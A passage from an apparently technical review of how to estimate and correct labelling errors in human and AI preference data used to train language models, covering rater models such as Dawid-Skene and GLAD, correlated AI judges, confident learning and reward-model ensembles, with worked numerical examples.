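Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to estimate. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Compared with independent raters, a standard formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,000 labels are therefore about as informative as 48 independent ones. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured this correlation for preference raters.

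The most direct of their five predictions is that raters increasingly prefer unconditional support as they are exposed to more distressing material. Testing it requires individual rating histories, which companies don't publish. Their proposed pilot instead compares the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, to check whether the measures of that style are reliable. The pilot could not show that stress had affected human labels, because an AI model, GPT-4o, judged the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training.

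A developer with timestamps and rater names could run a better test. The developer would first shuffle the prompts, because preferences might appear to drift if distressing prompts arrive late in a batch, and then place gold items at random points in each session and compare each rater's early answers with their later ones. Comparing different raters would be misleading, because those who choose to work long sessions may differ from those who stop early. A rise in all kinds of errors would suggest fatigue, while a rise only on pairs where the wrong response offers more emotional support would fit the proposed bias.

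### How much label error these features explain

None of these studies reports what share of all preference-label errors its features explain. In the closest result, a few features account for most of the predictable signal in seven datasets, but that signal includes correct labels as well as errors.

The figures from Hosking and colleagues allow a rough calculation for judgements of factual error. If the crowd missed some errors but never reported one that wasn't there, its error rates would be the gaps between the two groups: 16.1% with no instruction, 5.4% for cautious responses and 22.3% for authoritative ones. If the three styles are equally common, the average error rate, ē, is 14.6%, and the variance between styles is about 4% of the total variance, ē(1 − ē).

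Even this figure is probably too high, because sampling error in the small expert sample inflates the differences between styles. So tone can change the crowd's error rate by a factor of about four and still explain little about which individual judgements are wrong. The remaining 96% could depend on the topic, the rater or how easy a claim was to check, so it isn't necessarily random.

The calculation covers error marks on text that the researchers deliberately varied in tone, so it doesn't apply to preference datasets in general. To get a comparable figure for a preference dataset, a developer would need a random sample of pairs with gold labels, the crowd's labels for the same pairs, and a record of the responses' features and the labelling conditions. She would then have to check how well the features and conditions predict labelling errors on pairs she had left out of the analysis.

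## Dawid-Skene and other models of individual raters

Label errors can depend on the rater as well as on the responses and the working conditions. A developer can measure each rater's accuracy with gold items, but those are expensive. Several statistical models estimate accuracy from the labels alone, using the pattern of agreement between raters. Most of these models derive from a method for handling medical records.

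### A hidden correct label and a table of errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered doctors who record different answers for the same patient. Their model estimates each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Applied to preference labels, it makes three assumptions:

1. Each pair has one correct label, which nobody observes.
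2. Each rater has a fixed chance of giving each label for each correct answer. The table of these chances is the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Raters err independently. Among pairs with the same correct answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely.

Here is a confusion matrix for a rater who leans towards the first response:

| | Rater chooses first | Rater chooses second |
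|---|---|---|
| First response is better | 85% | 15% |
| Second response is better | 35% | 65% |

This is the class-dependent noise model described earlier. It can't capture a preference for long responses when labels are recorded as "first" or "second", but an analyst can capture one by recording them as "longer" or "shorter" instead. The matrix then gives the rater's error rates when the longer response is better and when the shorter one is.

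Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, show how the model can overrule a majority. In their invented example, two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 1 is correct for 20% of items. When category 2 is correct, the first two raters still choose category 1 on 40% and 30% of items. The third rater wrongly chooses category 2 on only 10% of category 1 items. Multiplying the chances gives

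category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 1 therefore has a probability of 0.00975 / 0.08655, or 11%, even though most raters chose it. If both categories were equally common, as in shuffled preference data, its probability would be 34%, and the other category would still be more likely.

### The algorithm on 100 pairs

This calculation requires the raters' error rates, and estimating those seems to require the correct labels. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm solves this by alternating between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates.

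Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same 100 pairs. None of them has a position bias, so we can describe each rater with a single accuracy.

| Votes | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 11 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 15 |
| Cal disagrees with the other two | 23 |

The algorithm can start by treating every majority label as correct. Ana is then wrong on 11 pairs, so her accuracy is 89%. Ben's is 85% and Cal's is 77%.

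The expectation step uses these accuracies to calculate how likely each majority is to be right. When Ana disagrees with the others, either she is wrong and they are right, or the reverse:

Ana wrong, Ben and Cal right: 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072

Ana right, Ben and Cal wrong: 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031

The majority therefore has a 70% chance of being right. The same calculation gives 83% when Ben disagrees, 93% when Cal does, and 99% when all three agree.

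The maximisation step recalculates each rater's accuracy as the average probability that their labels are right. For Ana, this is

(51 × 0.994 + 11 × 0.299 + 15 × 0.827 + 23 × 0.932) / 100 = 87.8%

The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene's abstract describes it as "slow but sure", and that fits this example:

| | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Final |
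|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Ben | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Cal | 77.0% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Under the final estimates, the majority is right only 51% of the time when Ana disagrees with it. The model's labels still match the majority vote on all 100 pairs, but the model also identifies 11 pairs on which the majority is barely more likely to be right than wrong. A developer could send those pairs back for more labels.

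### Why three raters are enough

The final accuracies also follow directly from how often the raters agree. Ana and Ben agree on 74 pairs (51 + 23), Ana and Cal on 66, and Ben and Cal on 62. If two raters have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and err independently, their agreement rate is

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Write d = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂. Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first rater is

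d₁ = √[ (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1) ]

For Ana, this is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. The equivalent formulas give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cal.

The negative square roots fit equally well and give accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. To choose between the two solutions, the analyst has to assume the raters are mostly right.

With only two raters, the model has more unknowns than the votes can determine. An agreement rate of 82% could mean that both raters are 90% accurate, or that one is perfect and the other is 82% accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless applied the model to two AI classifiers of code comments. The researchers took their starting values from 400 human labels and built in an assumption that the classifiers were usually right, so the results depend on those values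 and that assumption.

### When every rater follows the same wrong rule

Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Cal all use the rule of preferring responses with citations, and that this rule picks the worse response on 20% of pairs. Ana follows the rule 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%, on every kind of pair. Their agreement depends only on how often each follows the rule, so it doesn't change.

| | Independent errors | Shared wrong rule on 20% of pairs |
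|---|---|---|
| Agreement rates | 74%, 66%, 62% | 74%, 66%, 62% |
| Estimated accuracies | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| True accuracies | 90%, 80%, 70% | 74%, 68%, 62% |
| Unanimous labels that are right | 99% | 79% |

Ana's true accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. The model's estimate of the correct labels includes the shared bias, so the model measures how well each rater follows the rule. Adding more raters who follow the same rule would make the model more confident in the wrong labels.

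The result can be worse if one rater doesn't share the bias. Suppose two raters follow the wrong rule 90% of the time, and a third picks the truly better response 90% of the time. The biased raters agree with each other on 82% of pairs and with the third on 69.2%. The formula then gives the biased raters an accuracy of 90% and the accurate rater 74%, when the true figures are the other way around. Similarly, a lone expert in a group that trusts invented citations would be rated the least accurate.

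Raters can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which people marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify ones, so their agreement on these names overstated their accuracy.

With three raters of this kind, there are as many unknowns as agreement rates, so the fit provides no test of independence. A fourth rater provides one, because independent errors imply

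(2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₃₄ − 1) = (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₄ − 1)

Shared errors can be tested for by comparing how often pairs of raters agree. If four raters choose between two responses, err independently, and are each as accurate on one comparison as on another, then (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) = (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1), where aᵢⱼ is the rate at which raters i and j agree. If all four are 80% accurate, every pair agrees 68% of the time and both sides equal 0.13. If raters 1 and 2 share a habit that raises their agreement to 80%, the left side rises to 0.22 and the two sides no longer match. But the test can't detect a wrong rule that all four follow, because it leaves every agreement rate unchanged.

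### A common lean that the votes can reveal

The model can sometimes detect a bias that every rater has, provided the bias doesn't make them err on the same pairs. In the last section, a simple count of labels could not show whether raters had a length bias or the longer responses were better. Having several labels on each pair can help distinguish these two cases.

Consider three raters who choose the longer response on 90% of pairs when it is better and on 40% when it is worse. Each case makes up half of the pairs. Compare them with three raters who have no length bias and are 79% accurate, in a dataset where the longer response is better 76% of the time. Both groups choose the longer response 65% of the time and agree with one another 67% of the time, but their votes split differently:

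| Votes for the longer response | Raters with a length bias | Raters without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| 0 | 10.8% | 12.7% |

A thousand pairs would usually be enough to tell these two apart. If labels were recorded as "longer" and "shorter", Dawid and Skene's model would recover the error rates of both groups.

The estimate relies on the assumption that each rater has the same 40% chance of being misled by every short but better response. But some short answers probably seem inadequate to everyone while others seem fine. Raters would then err on the same pairs, and the extra agreement would inflate the model's estimates of their accuracy.

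### Difficult pairs and misleading pairs

GLAD, a model from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, allows some items to be harder than others. It sets the chance of a correct label at

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β, which is always positive, is higher for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 62% when it is 0.25. For a rater with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 53%.

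In a simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper reports 25 good raters for every bad one, but at that ratio majority vote would almost never have been wrong. The results fit 25 bad raters for every good one, so they probably show how GLAD performs when a few skilled raters are outnumbered.

Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on real raters, who had to distinguish smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs. Two certified experts supplied the reference labels. GLAD matched them on 78.1% of images and majority vote on 71.9%, a difference of ten images. Labeling every smile social would have matched them on 64%. Each image had about 22 crowd labels, enough for most random errors to cancel, yet GLAD's labels still differed from the experts' on 22% of images. The crowd may have shared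 a misconception about smiles, or the experts may have mislabeled some images.

GLAD assumes that harder items push raters towards guessing. A rater with positive ability is right more than half the time on every item, so the model can't represent a pair that misleads capable people. If seven of nine good raters prefer a response that uses the Sieve of Eratosthenes for the wrong problem, GLAD will tend to treat their answer as correct and lower its estimates of the ability of the two raters who spotted the mistake.

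### Rater quality inside the Bradley-Terry model

Both models so far need several labels on the same item. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, avoid this requirement by adding rater quality to the Bradley-Terry model. Raters can then be compared through the objects they rank, even if no two of them see the same pair. Let p be the probability that A is preferred to B according to their scores. In this model, called Crowd-BT, rater k chooses A with probability

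η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

where η_k is the rater's chance of reporting the true preference. This is the earlier formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate for each rater.

Chen and colleagues tested it on 12,728 comparisons by 624 paid raters, who decided which of two texts was harder to read. The 491 texts had known difficulty levels from 1 to 12. The table shows how often each method, at its best setting, correctly ordered two texts of different levels.

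| Method | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley-Terry | 67.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 68.2% |
| Crowd-BT | 69.8% |

Modelling the raters gained 2.8 points over majority vote and 1.6 over giving every label equal weight. The raters were known to be good at this task, which left little to gain. Taking a majority first discards information, because a 3–2 vote then counts the same as a 5–0 vote.

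About half of the raters had an estimated quality (η) close to 1, but they could still have made mistakes. Crowd-BT attributes many errors to texts being similar in difficulty, and η reflects only the remaining errors. Each rater also gave only about 20 labels, and someone who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of labeling all 20 correctly.

In simulations where most raters were wrong, with an average rater quality of 33%, Crowd-BT ordered just 11% of pairs of objects correctly when every rater's initial quality was set to perfect. It had converged to the reversed solution. Setting initial quality from each rater's score on five gold pairs raised the figure to 90%.

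Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, proposed a similar method for chatbot leaderboards, but they multiply the score difference by the rater's ability. Their formula suits a rater who struggles with close calls, while the Crowd-BT formula suits one who sometimes clicks carelessly even when the choice is clear. For example, with a score difference of 1, a rater with an am-ELO ability of 0.5 and a rater with a Crowd-BT quality of 0.75 both pick the better response about 62% of the time. With a difference of 3, the am-ELO rater picks it 82% of the time and the Crowd-BT rater only 73%.

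In am-ELO, a rater's ability measures how consistent their votes are with the overall ranking. Liu and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard could warn or exclude raters with low ability and reward those with high ability. This policy would catch random voters, and in simulations the method identified raters whose votes the researchers had altered. But the policy would also penalise someone who sincerely prefers short answers when most voters like long ones. The group-based model NUTMEG, described earlier, reduces this problem by allowing each group its own correct answer.

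### Reliability learned during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, estimate rater reliability while training the language model. Their method needs only one label per pair, because the model's own prediction takes the place of other raters. If the model gives probability p to the recorded choice and the rater's reliability is η, the label is correct with probability

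w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

Suppose a rater's reliability is 90%. If the model gives the rater's label a probability of 95%, the label has a 99% chance of being correct, but if the model gives it 5%, the chance is 32%. In the second case, training puts a weight of 0.32 on the recorded choice and 0.68 on the opposite one. The rater's new reliability is the average of these probabilities of being correct over all their labels, and the two steps alternate as in the 1979 Dawid-Skene algorithm.

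Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but a developer with such a model would have little need for the labels. In practice, the model learns from the same raters it is used to assess. If they all favour confident answers, the model can learn that bias, assign their biased labels a high probability and rate the raters as reliable. Cao and colleagues also treat sincere differences of opinion as noise, because they want the model to learn a single collective preference.

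*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a related technique that adds a trained classifier to Dawid and Skene's model as an extra rater that labels every item. This links raters who labeled few of the same items. But a classifier trained on the raters' labels tends to repeat their predictable errors, so its mistakes are not independent of theirs.

In the main experiments, the preference data didn't record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one virtual rater. These experiments therefore tested a correction for an unknown overall error rate and couldn't show any benefit from telling raters apart. The method improved win rates on two chatbot benchmarks for all four training algorithms they tried, by up to 7 points.

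The largest gain depended heavily on the reliability assumed at the start. The table shows results for one model, Mistral-7B, trained with DPO:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | 12.4% |
| Starting reliability 0.55 | 31.4% | 11.8% |
| Starting reliability 0.75 | 31.1% | 12.4% |
| Starting reliability 0.9 | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Starting reliability 0.99 | 30.9% | 12.3% |

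The researchers used 0.9 in their main experiments because it performed best. At the other values, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was only 2.4 to 2.9 points, and scores on Arena-Hard did not improve. Because the researchers compared these values on the same benchmarks they used to report their results, the 7-point gain probably overstates what a developer should expect on new data.

In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues did test whether the method recovers reliability. They copied the UltraFeedback dataset for one or two simulated raters, added random errors and used GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, including when one rater got worse and the other didn't. But the added errors were random, so they met the model's assumptions. The experiment shows that the method can measure injected noise, but not how it would handle real people with overlapping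 biases.

### AI judges that err together

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's model for combining several AI raters that may each have their own biases. It notes that the model does better than majority vote when the raters have different error patterns. However, AI judges often have similar error patterns.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between a judge's errors across repeated runs on the same pair. They ran each judge several times per pair, with enough randomness for its verdict to vary, and took a majority vote. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the runs are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

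This correlation equals Var[e(x)] / [ē(1 − ē)], the systematic share of the uncertainty about whether a label is wrong. For the Qwen3 judges, at least 94% of the uncertainty therefore depended on the pair, and the rest came from chance variation between runs. These judges behaved much like the raters in the fixed dataset described earlier, who always mislabel the same pairs. For the MiniMax judges, the systematic share was about two-thirds.

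Even the lower correlation removes most of the benefit of voting. The table applies the formula that Yang and colleagues used to an invented judge that is right 75% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.70 | 75.6% |
| 0.95 | 75.0% |

The results fit this pattern. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. For juries made from repeated runs of one judge, predictions that assumed independence were off by a median of about 8 points on LLMBar and 9 points on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. Allowing for the correlation reduced both median errors to less than one point.

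Treating repeated runs of one judge as separate raters in Dawid and Skene's model would therefore be badly misleading. If a judge is right on 46% of pairs and its errors have a correlation of 0.95 between runs, two runs agree on about 97.5% of pairs. The three-rater formula would give an accuracy estimate of about 99%.

Juries that combined different AI models also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent, although Yang and colleagues don't report a correlation for them. All the judges had the same prompt, and they may have learned similar habits from similar training data. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the human reference labels. On PandaLM, however, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human labels, while people had a kappa of 0.92 with their colleagues, so human disagreement doesn't explain the whole gap.

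*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human raters and AI judges in one model. Each person has a confusion matrix for "A", "B" and "tie". Each AI judge has a position parameter that shifts its verdict towards the response in the position it favours. Swapping the order of the responses reveals the size of this shift. The model assumes that a person's confusion matrix is the same for every pair, so it can't represent someone who errs mainly when the worse response is longer. It also has no term for errors that several judges share for reasons other than position.

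### Rater identities and overlapping labels

Estimating individual accuracy requires a dataset that identifies which labels came from the same person and links raters through shared pairs or objects. Many preference datasets lack at least one of these features.

| Dataset | Labels available | Use for a rater model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's comparisons | Usually one per comparison | Too little overlap for Dawid and Skene's model |
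| UltraFeedback-based data used by Cao and colleagues | No rater information | Overall error rate only |
| PRISM | Scores that can be linked to each person | People scored their own conversations, so they rarely overlap |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes on the voter's own prompt | Links raters only through the chatbots they compare |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five per pair before filtering | Needs the unfiltered labels |
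| MultiPref | Four per pair, two of them from experts | Suitable if each label has a lasting rater code |

Filtering labels by agreement can ruin the estimates of rater accuracy. Suppose five raters, each 80% accurate, choose between two responses, and the developer keeps the three labels that agree best. At least three of the five always match, so the labels kept for each pair are unanimous. A rater model would then estimate that every rater is perfectly accurate, even though 6% of the pairs would have the wrong label.

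MultiPref has about 40,000 labels. If 200 people had each labelled 200 pairs chosen at random, any two of them would share only about three pairs. The formula for three raters would be useless with so little overlap. The EM algorithm works better because it combines evidence from everyone who labelled any of the same pairs as a given rater. Even if the correct labels were known, an accuracy of 80% measured on 200 labels would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and estimating the correct labels adds to the uncertainty.

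None of the results above shows how much accuracy varies among the people who label chatbot responses. In the tests with real raters and known answers, people judged smiles and reading difficulty, and Cao and colleagues' test of reliability on chatbot data used simulated raters. A developer could find out by fitting a rater model to labels like MultiPref's and comparing each person's estimated accuracy with their measured accuracy on gold items. If the estimates were much higher, the likely causes would be a bias that the raters share or mistakes in the gold labels.

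## Confident learning and other model-based error estimates

Many preference datasets have one label per pair and no record of who gave it, so a developer can't retest the raters or model them individually. The developer can still train a classifier on most of the labels, use it to predict the rest, and flag labels that differ from its predictions as possible errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) designed the best-known method of this kind, confident learning, for classification tasks such as naming the object in a photograph.

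### From predictions to a noise rate

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 500 labelled "first response better" and 500 "second response better". The developer divides them into four parts, trains a classifier on three and predicts the labels in the fourth. She repeats this, holding out a different part each time, until every pair has a prediction from a classifier trained without that pair's label, because a classifier trained on the label might just reproduce it.

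Each class then gets a threshold, which is the average probability the classifier gave that class on pairs labelled with it. If the thresholds are 0.70 for "first" and 0.66 for "second", a pair labelled "first" counts as a probable error when the classifier gives "second" a probability of at least 0.66. If it gives "second" only 0.60, neither class reaches its threshold and the pair is not counted.

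| | Probably first | Probably second | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "first" | 320 | 80 | 100 |
| Labelled "second" | 40 | 360 | 100 |

The method scales each row up to its full total to include the uncounted pairs. In the top row, 80 of the 400 counted labels (20%) look wrong, which scales up to 100 of the full 500. The bottom row gives 50. The estimated noise rate is therefore 150 / 1,000, or 15%.

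The developer can flag the 120 pairs that counted as probable errors. Alternatively, she can flag as many as the estimate suggests, taking the 100 least probable "first" labels and the 50 least probable "second" labels. She then removes the flagged pairs and trains on the rest.

### Which errors the method finds

Northcutt and colleagues assume class-dependent noise, meaning that every item in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. Under this assumption, they prove that confident learning finds every error and flags nothing else if correct labels are sufficiently common and the classifier's probabilities match the raters' true error rates. The result still holds when the probabilities are somewhat off, as long as each stays on the right side of its threshold.

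The scattered dataset from earlier, in which every label has a 25% chance of being wrong, meets this assumption. An ideal classifier gives the better response 75% on every pair. The threshold is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, so the method counts every pair under its correct class and flags exactly the wrong labels. The other two invented datasets give different results:

| | Scattered | Mixed | Fixed |
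|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Flagged labels | 25% | 15% | 0% |

These figures assume that the pairs raters always mislabel have something in common that the classifier can learn. The classifier then predicts the raters' wrong labels, so confident learning doesn't flag them. If those pairs have nothing in common, the classifier can't predict the errors from the text, and confident learning flags all of them. A retest of the fixed dataset would find no disagreement in either case, because it detects only errors that change from one occasion to the next.

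### When the classifier learns the raters' bias

Now suppose the shorter response is better in 200 of the 1,000 pairs, but raters choose the longer one 90% of the time. These pairs have 180 wrong labels and 20 correct ones. In the other 800, raters mislabel a random 10%. A classifier that learns both patterns gives 90% probability to the longer response in the first group and to the better response in the second. The threshold is 0.82 for both classes.

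| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 80 | 180 |
| Correct labels | 20 | 720 |

The method flags the 20 correct labels in the biased group because they break the pattern. It estimates a noise rate of 10%, when the true rate is 26%. Predicting each label with a classifier that wasn't trained on it doesn't help, because the bias is the same in all four parts of the data.

Cleaning also makes the bias more consistent. Once the developer removes the flagged pairs, the longer response wins all 180 remaining comparisons in the biased group, up from 90%. The overall share of wrong labels still falls, from 26% to 20%, so a test on ordinary pairs could show an improvement.

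An analyst who suspects a length bias could record the labels as "longer" and "shorter", as with the rater models described earlier, which turns the bias into class-dependent noise. But the method still can't distinguish bias from a small difference in quality. Suppose raters choose the longer response 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 60% in the other half, and the classifier predicts exactly these rates. The rates could arise because the shorter response is better throughout the second half and raters are biased, or because the longer response is always better, but only slightly so in the second half.

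| | Biased raters | Close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 35% | 25% |
| Flagged, with labels recorded as "longer" or "shorter" | 35% | 35% |
| Flagged labels that are really wrong | All | 1 in 7 |
| Estimated noise rate, with labels recorded as "first" or "second" | 10% | 10% |

The thresholds are 0.78 for "longer" and 0.34 for "shorter", so the method treats the shorter response as better throughout the second half of both datasets. Recording the labels by position avoids these false flags, but then no pair in the second half reaches the threshold of 0.67. The method extrapolates from the clearer half and underestimates the noise in both cases. The labels and predictions are identical in the two datasets, so only outside evidence about which response is better could distinguish them.

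### Estimates from 1% to 48%

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied confident learning to five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, the open-source software that Northcutt and colleagues released, and divided the number of flagged samples by the total.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
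| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data) | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The figures in the last column don't measure how often raters preferred the worse of two responses, so they don't rank the datasets by how carefully they were labeled. Pan and colleagues come close to reading them that way, since they treat the first three datasets as clean enough to serve as ground truth in their experiments.

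A sample here is one response to a prompt, with a score. The first three datasets score helpfulness (0 to 4), overall quality (1 to 10) and severity of harm (0 to 3). For their experiments, the researchers turned each score into a yes-or-no label by splitting at the median, according to their appendix, although the main text mentions the mean. The noise estimates presumably use the same labels. If so, a flag means that a response's score fell on the unexpected side of the cut-off. If two responses to the same prompt both score above the cut-off, their labels don't record which is better.

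A median split can also be very uneven when many scores are tied. For HelpSteer, Pan and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.063 and an R² of 0.308. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, their variance is 0.063 / (1 − 0.308), or 0.091, so about 10% of test labels are in one class and 90% in the other. If the full dataset is split the same way, the rarer class has about 2,900 samples. The 1,013 flags are a small share of all labels, but they could be as much as a third of that class.

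A low error estimate can also occur when the labels share a bias. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, and if GPT-4 has a consistent bias that a classifier can learn, the estimate would count the biased labels as correct.

Pan and colleagues don't describe how they prepared the labels for HH-RLHF and SHP. HH-RLHF consists of pairs, so each pair may have supplied two samples, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. The 321,600 samples would then come from 160,800 pairs.

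If that is what happened, the method would report noise even in perfect data. Suppose every label is correct and the two responses in a pair vary independently in quality. A classifier given one response at a time can at best determine how that response ranks among all responses. A response better than 80% of the others has an 80% chance of being the chosen one. Both thresholds then come to two-thirds, and the estimated noise rate is 17%. The estimate would be higher if the two responses to a prompt tended to be similar in quality, because a good response would then often lose to another good one.

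Northcutt and colleagues point out that confident learning doesn't count an item if its predicted probabilities are low for every class. With two classes, this protection fails in the extreme case where the classifier's predictions are unrelated to the labels. The thresholds are averages of those predictions, so they add up to about 1, and nearly every item reaches one threshold or the other. If the predictions fall evenly around their average, about half of the labels contradict them. The 48% for SHP is close to half. It could mean that the labels are largely random, that they depend on something missing from the text, or that the classifier was too weak.

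Pan and colleagues don't report which classifier they used or give its accuracy on held-out labels, which would help to interpret the estimate. The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF isn't comparable with the share of labels that annotators reversed in the human audit described earlier.

Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much of the data their training method may ignore, so an inflated estimate lets it ignore too much. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with the text than wrong ones. They expect this assumption to fail in "adversarial scenarios" where errors imitate real patterns, but annotators who share a preference for long answers would cause the same problem without an adversary.

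### Ensembles and committees of reward models

A reward model can also flag a label by scoring the rejected response above the chosen one. According to Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, the second part of *Secrets of RLHF* (2024) introduced an early version of this approach. That paper trained reward models on the dataset to be cleaned, subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and found many negative gaps. Yeh and Li followed the original setup by training eight models with different random seeds and averaging their gaps. They then treated a fixed share of the pairs, those with the lowest average gaps, as mislabelled.

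Averaging removes chance effects of training that affect only one model. It doesn't remove a bias in the labels, because all eight models learn from the same labels. In the example with 200 biased pairs, each model would learn that the longer response usually wins, and the 20 correct labels would have some of the lowest gaps. The method also can't estimate an error rate, because the developer chooses the share to flag. If that share were 20%, the method would flag 20% of a dataset with no label errors.

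A committee of reward models trained on other data is less likely to reproduce the quirks of one group of raters, though its members could still share a bias. Yeh and Li compared both approaches, among 13 cleaning methods, on four datasets. Their committee had six members and flagged a label if most of them disagreed with it. They trained a language model, Llama3-8B, on each cleaned dataset with DPO and scored its responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

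| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Ensemble flags, pairs removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Ensemble flags, labels reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee flags, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee flags, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Only the 6,000 most complex prompts kept | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

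Reversing the labels that the committee flagged worked less well than removing them on every dataset. If most of those labels had simply been the wrong way round, reversing them should have worked at least as well. Reversing also did worse than no cleaning on three datasets. The exception was HH-RLHF, where more of the flagged labels may have been real reversals. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, as described earlier, did gain from reversing its discarded labels, so the result depends on how the developer selects the labels to reverse.

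The last row of the table is a useful control because its filter uses only the prompts, not the labels. It beat removal by the ensemble on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. A better model after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the cleaning found label errors. Removal by the committee beat the prompt filter on all four datasets, but the final scores came from another reward model, which may share the committee's preferences.

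Yeh and Li also varied the share of pairs that the ensemble removed. They conclude that the best share is between 20% and 30%, which they say fits the known amount of noise in datasets such as HH-RLHF. Their average scores don't show a consistent optimum. The best share tried was 30% for HH-RLHF, 20% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% for HelpSteer2, and on UltraFeedback every share did worse than no removal. A clear optimum still wouldn't be an error rate, because removing pairs with vague prompts can help even when their labels are correct.

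### A flip probability for every pair

Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), keeps every pair and gives each its own flip probability, ε(x), in the formula for random flips. A logistic regression estimates ε(x) from length and the other features described earlier. Training alternates between the language model and the regression, using the same labels for both.

The estimated flip probability, ε(x), determines how much each label affects the language model's training. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 10%, ordinary DPO gives the label a weight of 0.90 because that probability is so low. FA-DPO reduces the weight to 0.40 if ε(x) is 10% and to zero if it is 50%. If ε(x) is 90%, the weight is −0.09, and training slightly favours the other response.

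Xu and colleagues tested the method by generating a rule that gave each label a flip probability, then reversing every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. The table shows how often a small model then ranked unaltered UltraFeedback pairs correctly.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
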